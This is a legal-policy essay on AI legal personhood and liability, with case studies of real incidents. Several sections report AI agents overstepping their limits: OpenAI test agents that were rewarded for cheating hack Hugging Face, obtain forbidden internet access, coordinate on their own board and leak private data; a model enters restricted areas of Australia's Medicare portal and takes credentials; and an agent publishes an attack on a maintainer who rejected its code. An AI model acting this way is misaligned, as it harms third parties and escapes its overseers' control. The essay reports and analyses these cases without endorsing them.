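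This is a strong argument against creating machine persons carelessly, though according to the article, very careful planning might make them accountable. The Tin Council's creditors would have been protected if the states had guaranteed its debts. Many humans can't pay for the harm they cause either, and nobody concludes that they shouldn't be legal persons. But a company could create thousands of machine persons without assets to do its dangerous work, which it can't do with humans.

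### A machine that owns 1,000 euros

Suppose the law made Dana's shopping agent a legal person and the only one liable for what it bought. The agent has 1,000 euros, and the heater fire costs the student 50,000. She gets 1,000 euros and has to bear the other 49,000 herself.

The low balance also removes the agent's financial reason to take care. Suppose a service for checking recalls costs 500 euros a year and would prevent a 4 percent annual chance of such a fire. The service is worth buying, since it prevents expected harm of 0.04 × 50,000 = 2,000 euros a year. But the agent can lose only the 1,000 euros it has, so the service saves it an expected 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 euros a year. An agent that counted only its own money wouldn't pay for the service, and neither would a company that stood to lose only that balance.

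Lawmakers could require every AI person to hold at least 50,000 euros. In a paper recommended by Solum (2026) in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such rules lose their force because AI persons cost almost nothing to create. For example, a delivery firm that runs its business through one AI person with 500,000 euros could split it into ten with 50,000 euros each and still meet the requirement. If one of them then did 300,000 euros' worth of harm, its victims could collect only 50,000 euros, whereas before the split they could have collected the full amount.

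Compulsory insurance is the obvious alternative, but Zucca warns that many machine persons will run on the same underlying model and share its defects. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing 50,000 euros of harm. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing 500,000 euros. If they all come from one defect, there will usually be no claims, but in about one year in a hundred there will be 1,000, costing 50 million euros. The average annual cost is the same, but an insurer that has prepared for only ten claims will fail before it can pay all the victims.

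Insurance regulators already require insurers to hold capital for bad years, and the amount must often give them a 99.5 percent chance of surviving any given year. A shared defect with a 0.3 percent chance of causing harm in a given year could fall outside that requirement, in which case preventing the defect would not reduce the required capital. The rule would then give a developer almost no reward for preventing it.

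The developer is best placed to fix a shared defect, but Zucca says it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules. He compares the developer to a bank that packages its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such a bank keep at least 5 percent of the risk, though for somewhat different reasons. To give an AI developer enough reason to take care, the law would have to leave it with nearly all the loss its customers can't pay.

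Zucca thinks limited liability for AI persons could work if courts counted all the entities under common control together, and made developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models and hold enough capital to do so. Bryson could accept much of this, since she regards the large models as corporate infrastructure. But these rules work by holding the people and companies behind the machine liable, and the law could adopt most of them without making the machine a person.

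### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The best-known proposal to make machines legal persons came from the European Parliament. In February 2017 it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider creating a legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution wasn't law. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a registration system, none of which requires a robot to be a person.

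The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that any changes to the law should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states have to apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the developer of a defective shopping agent could be liable much as the manufacturer of a defective heater is.

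Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, legal scholars whose explanation Gervais and Nay discuss, think the 2017 proposal failed because nobody had made clear which legal rules would apply to whom. They see personhood as only a bundle of legal rules and find nothing wrong with the idea itself. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made a similar complaint in 2017, but also thought the likely drawbacks of machine persons were too great.

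### Treating the machine's acts as somebody else's

Gervais and Nay propose attributing what a machine does to a human or a company. One model is vicarious liability, which can make employers liable for acts of their employees that they neither wanted nor foresaw. American statutes on electronic contracts similarly let software make a binding agreement without human review, because somebody decided to use the software for that purpose. If Dana's software agent buys a heater, the shop has a contract with Dana.

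Attribution is harder when the machine does something nobody chose. Gervais and Nay think courts can still treat the machine's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A court would consider how much initiative the system had, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and where the company used it. Gervais and Nay put AI agents through a series of failures in fifty trials, and none drifted from its goal. They conclude that a court could find enough purpose in such behaviour to attribute it to somebody, but not that the agents had minds.

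Gervais and Nay argue that treating a machine's acts as intentional does not effectively make it a person, because the attribution gives it no rights and leaves the responsibility with a human or a company. A court can also treat conduct as intentional in a contract dispute without doing so in a criminal trial. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among the developer, the company that deploys the system, whoever builds it into a workflow, and the user. Where nobody can prove that a particular person was careless, they suggest compulsory insurance, pooled compensation funds or liability for the whole enterprise.

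This would stop Dana and the developer from blaming the agent, but they could still blame each other. It also addresses Bryson's worry that companies might benefit from making their software hard to understand, because a court could draw conclusions against a company that deployed a system and can't explain what the system did.

California put part of this into law with AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the excuse Bryson fears without defining what kind of thing the agent is. The defendant may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Dana could therefore argue that she had no way of knowing about the recall, but not that the agent made its own decision.

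### Statutes against AI personhood

Other American states have passed laws against AI personhood itself. Idaho passed the first in 2022, which denies personhood to AI, animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. Liebman reports that its sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood.

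Tennessee took a narrower approach in April 2026. Its amendment, quoted in LegiList's *SB 837*, excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists it as Public Chapter 781.

Lists of the states that prohibit AI personhood don't always agree. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota. Liebman writes that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill before passing it in 2023, and that the law now gives only a general definition of "person". Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with a prohibition in *The Rights Monster* (2026). Idaho, Utah and Tennessee are clear cases, and the total may depend on whether North Dakota is counted.

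Several other states have considered bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no step after 21 April and doesn't show it becoming law. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), an Ohio bill would go further and stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. It was still in a House committee in March 2026. A Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027 that would exclude AI from the definition of a person, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

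Some of the sponsors share Bryson's concern. According to The Regulatory Review, the Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". But the Ohio sponsor relied on the belief that humans bear God's image, and several of the bills are mainly meant to prevent rivers from having rights. The Regulatory Review objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. A legislature can still repeal them, but someone has to persuade it to. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

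These statutes don't stop an AI from running a company, which is already a legal person. Gervais and Nay say that several states' laws allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Liebman notes that the bans preserve personhood for companies, and cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's law conflicts with the personhood of companies operated by AI. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a similar kind of company, run entirely by an AI agent.

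Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for "non-human corporations" in June 2026. tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* reports his argument that legal personality and limited liability would let the state tax, supervise, penalise and shut down companies run by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that nobody can frighten an AI with prison.

The bill was more cautious than the announcement. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it and would be liable for damage its AI did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that it would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability. If such a company had 1,000 euros and did 50,000 euros' worth of harm, its victims could presumably pursue the promoter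 for the other 49,000. This would answer much of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection, provided the promoter had the money.

### When nobody can find an owner

The case for limited personhood is strongest when an agent has no traceable owner. Gervais and Nay assume that an AI system's design always leads back to an identifiable person or company, but that is little help if the owner has died and the agent is still earning money, as Leibo and colleagues imagine. A legislature could limit such an agent's personhood to a duty to pay for harm and the capacity to be sued.

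Even that may be unnecessary, because a court could perhaps seize the agent's money as it would seize a cask of wine whose owner was unknown. If an agent can't legally own property, the money must belong to somebody else, quite possibly the dead owner's heirs. The victim could then sue the estate, which would include whatever the agent had earned.

This gives the old dispute about ships some practical importance. If suing a thing only gives a court power over property, a court in Utah could probably seize an agent's money without recognising the agent as a person. If suing makes the thing a defendant in its own right, Utah's statute might prevent the seizure.

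The table shows what a victim with losses of 50,000 euros would receive if the machine had 1,000 euros of its own.

| Who is liable | If the operator is known and solvent | If nobody can find the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The operator | 50,000 | 1,000, if a court can seize the machine's money |
| The machine alone, with compulsory insurance for 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000, if somebody kept paying the premiums |
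| The operator, with a public fund for untraceable cases | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Making the machine a legal person doesn't increase the victim's compensation in either column. When she receives the full amount, it comes from the operator, an insurer or a fund. An ownerless agent could pay its own premiums, but it might stop paying, and the insurer might refuse to cover an agent that nobody maintains.

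Britain handles a similar problem with drivers through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund. It compensates people hurt by drivers who are uninsured or can't be traced. Companies that provide AI models could pay into a fund like this for AI accidents. The fund could compensate the victim first and pursue the owner if he turned up later. If the law instead limited compensation to the agent's own money, an owner who expected trouble would gain by disappearing.

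Registration would leave fewer agents untraceable. Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to be registered and kept under human control, and they want courts to be able to read the systems' decisions. The law professor Yonathan Arbel told CNA that Argentina's bill could require AI agents that deal with people and companies to have a digital identity. A heater shop could then refuse to sell to an agent without one.

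A ban on agents without a responsible human would go further, because the authorities could shut down such an agent before it hurt anyone. The ban wouldn't compensate anyone already hurt, though. Shutting the agent down would also end its income, so a court should secure its money first.

Limited personhood might still be useful for contracts. Suppose a landlord has paid an ownerless agent for a year of boiler repairs, and it stops sending anyone partway through. A compensation fund for injuries wouldn't help her. If the agent were a legal person, she could ask a court to enforce the contract against it. But someone would still have to hire a plumber, so the court would probably appoint an administrator, as courts do for insolvent companies, and a human would be in charge again.

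## Who answered for harm in actual cases

Bryson predicts that companies will evade responsibility if they can blame their machines. We can roughly check this against real cases by asking, for each one, what harm was done, what the company said caused it, who was held responsible, and what penalty followed.

### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and then asked for a partial refund. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

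Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

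This case is better evidence that a tribunal will reject a company's attempt to blame its AI than that a company made one. Rivers interpreted the airline's argument as treating the AI as a separate legal entity, but the airline never explained the argument, which would equally have covered a human in a call centre.

Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which didn't require a theory of what chatbots are. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. This compensated the customer but would be a weak deterrent. If only one misled passenger in fifty went to a tribunal, damages of that size would cost the airline about 13 dollars per misled passenger, while it kept about 650 from each of the others. The bad publicity probably did more to make airlines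 check their chatbots.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data, and a few agents copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

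OpenAI's first statement attributed the Hugging Face breach to a combination of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This claim is about causal responsibility and doesn't imply that no human was at fault.

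The same post gives many reasons to think humans were at fault. OpenAI had tested the agents with reduced safeguards, after training that rewarded some kinds of cheating. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, 93 percent were among those 198. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using such a board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't realise how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

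The case is hard to describe as a responsibility gap because, although no one at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, people there chose the tasks and safeguards and decided to restart the tests after the July problem. On Johnson's account, they would be responsible for taking the risk even if they couldn't have predicted the target.

OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The warning in May fell outside that period, so the independent review was not designed to establish who should have acted on it.

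OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and delayed some of its training runs. Floridi and Sanders would count the quarantine as censure of the model, whereas Schmitz and Bryson would see it as containment. OpenAI presumably lost something through the delay, but it imposed the delay on itself.

Everyone else who wanted answers went to OpenAI. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to let the company blame "a bunch of agents", according to thinkablereview's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*. A public-interest law group sued in September, claiming that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court to stop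 the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that he seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It thereby spread responsibility across the industry but put none on the machines. California's law against the autonomy defence may be one reason for OpenAI not to argue in court that its agents acted alone.

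IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Bonta wants a court order to make OpenAI fix the problem and a penalty of 2,500 dollars against each of two defendants for every violation he can prove. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total 400,000 dollars, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count many more violations, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more. Neither suit had produced a judgment by late November 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

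### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model was researching what Australia spends on medicines. It got into non-public areas of a government website even though the site had restricted its access. The site has statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Edison reports in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the model took credentials and technical files and left files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the direct consequences were minor but the incident was unacceptable.

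OpenAI said the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Albanese's office as similarly describing "a rogue AI agent". But Albanese still expected the company to answer for the breach. He said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to members of Parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

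No penalty followed. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

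Prosecutors would have had a difficult case in any event, because hacking offences usually require someone to know that the access is unauthorised, and OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. So the company may have avoided punishment without persuading anyone that the machine was to blame.

The inquiry recommended that the government consider a new offence to deal with this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended or knew about the break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". In his comparison with a gun, as in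 Bryson's with a dog, the owner is responsible for not taking precautions. The government hasn't yet decided how much a company would need to have known, or how to divide liability when several companies are involved.

The Australian government also plans to make companies report breaches by their AI agents. OpenAI notified the government of its breach in September, almost three months after it happened, through a low-level public email inbox. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that reporting is currently voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties. This would weaken the deterrent slightly, but victims can't hold anyone responsible if they never learn whose agent broke in.

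Anthropic had disclosed in the summer that its Claude models compromised three organisations during what thinkablereview calls misconfigured evaluations. If the evaluations were misconfigured, whoever set them up is at least partly at fault. The disclosure didn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily find out whether any of them asked for compensation.

### Responsibility laundering

In another case from 2026, nobody publicly answered for the harm. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent researched him and published a blog post attacking him as prejudiced. The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

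Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care physician at Johns Hopkins, discusses the case in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He warns that making AI systems legal persons, even in a limited way, would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people say the agent did it and they didn't. Bryson has a similar fear, but Schmitz and Bryson's ethics sink can arise from muddled design without anyone trying to deceive, whereas "laundering" suggests that someone benefits from passing on the blame.

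The Matplotlib case doesn't quite support the warning about personhood, because the agent wasn't a legal person and its owner escaped responsibility anyway. The owner could escape without Shambaugh believing that the bot was responsible. Shambaugh didn't know who owned it, so a law denying personhood to AI wouldn't have helped him.

Schiavi's proposed remedy would help more. He wants every agent to have written limits on what it may do and to whom, and a publicly named person who set those limits. That person would answer for the agent even when it exceeded them, and could switch it off without being punished by an employer. Records would connect each of the agent's actions to whoever authorised it. Shambaugh could then have complained to a named person. But a company could name a junior employee who had no real say over the agent, so Schiavi insists that the named person have real authority.

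### When the operator takes the blame

Madeleine Elish calls people who take the blame in this way "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, and a person with little control over a machine can similarly protect its makers from blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had actually closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument made it seem that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted.

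Early accounts of the Three Mile Island accident blamed the operators, who had made it much worse by reducing the cooling water after a valve stuck open. But a presidential commission found that poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room had contributed to their mistakes. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake. The manufacturer's engineers knew about the incident, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The nuclear regulator fined the company that ran the plant 155,000 dollars.

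The operators are an imperfect example of people without control, since they could have left the water running. But they lacked accurate information about what the machine was doing. Similarly, a company that puts a human in charge of an AI system may give her an off switch but no way to tell when to use it.

### Schmitz and Bryson's rules and a benefits decision

Schmitz and Bryson propose that public offices keep humans accountable, have staff who can verify the system, and preserve their legitimacy and stewardship. These three rules would protect both citizens and staff. An office is legitimate if it faithfully carries out laws that elected representatives have passed, and stewardship means keeping public services stable even when governments change or suppliers fail.

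Australia's robodebt scheme shows why such rules matter. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes it as an automated system that raised incorrect debts against welfare recipients. One cause of the errors was that the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. She earns 26,000 dollars that year, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system records her as earning that average while she was reporting no income, and issues a demand that she repay her benefits.

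To follow the accountability rule, the office must make a particular person responsible for the demand. Schmitz and Bryson say that this person must want to avoid punishment and have discretion. A caseworker who could lose her job over a wrong debt, but isn't allowed to cancel one, is a moral crumple zone. The office should either let her cancel it or hold a more senior official responsible, and that official must answer to an elected minister. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* similarly advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks of using AI. This satisfies the rule only if the executive can stop the organisation from using a system.

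Under the verification rule, the caseworker must be able to check the debt. She can do this if she has the woman's payslips, which show that the income stopped in July. If she sees only the amount of the debt, she can't check it, and Schmitz and Bryson think it would be wrong to blame her for it. She also needs time, because a caseworker with 120 files to approve in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each and will probably approve most of them unread.

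Even if staff checked every file, the scheme could break the rule on legitimacy and stewardship. The law bases a benefit on what someone earned when she claimed it, so a system that uses an annual average applies a different rule from the one Parliament passed. The office might also dismiss experienced caseworkers because the software made them seem unnecessary. If the supplier then went bankrupt, or thousands of people appealed at once, nobody left would know how to calculate a benefit by hand.

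These rules are hard to enforce when people don't know that a computer made a decision about them. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports on a review of what Australian agencies publish about automated decisions. Ten agencies had legal authority to automate decisions but didn't mention automation, and nine mentioned it without confirming whether they used it. Someone with a wrong debt can't easily find out who is accountable for a system if the agency doesn't disclose the system.

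### How much a few cases can show

These cases show that blaming a machine can fail. The Canadian tribunal ignored the chatbot's supposed independence, and Australian officials pursued OpenAI while calling its agent rogue. The cases also show that a company can avoid a penalty even if nobody accepts that the machine was responsible, because the law may require knowledge that nobody had, or the owner may stay anonymous.

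These cases can't show how often companies evade responsibility. When a company succeeds, the case rarely makes the news, since a passenger who believes that the chatbot alone was at fault doesn't go to a tribunal. Moffatt kept a screenshot and spent over a year pursuing a claim for less than 900 dollars. Even incidents that companies know about may stay private. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control when it told investigators about more than 80. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, so the cases that lead to lawsuits and parliamentary hearings are a small and unusual selection.

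In a less dramatic case from the same database, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report on welfare compliance for the Australian government for 439,000 dollars, and academics found that it cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee. A client is in a stronger position than a stranger whose systems an agent breaks into, because the client has a contract. It has paid for a sound report and needn't care whether a consultant or a program invented the references.

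A better test of Bryson's prediction would compare similar harms with and without AI. An aviation regulator could collect complaints from passengers who had received wrong fare information from chatbots or employees. If airlines refunded both groups equally often, using chatbots would not be helping them evade responsibility. If they refunded the chatbot group less often, the regulator could read their letters to see what excuse they gave.
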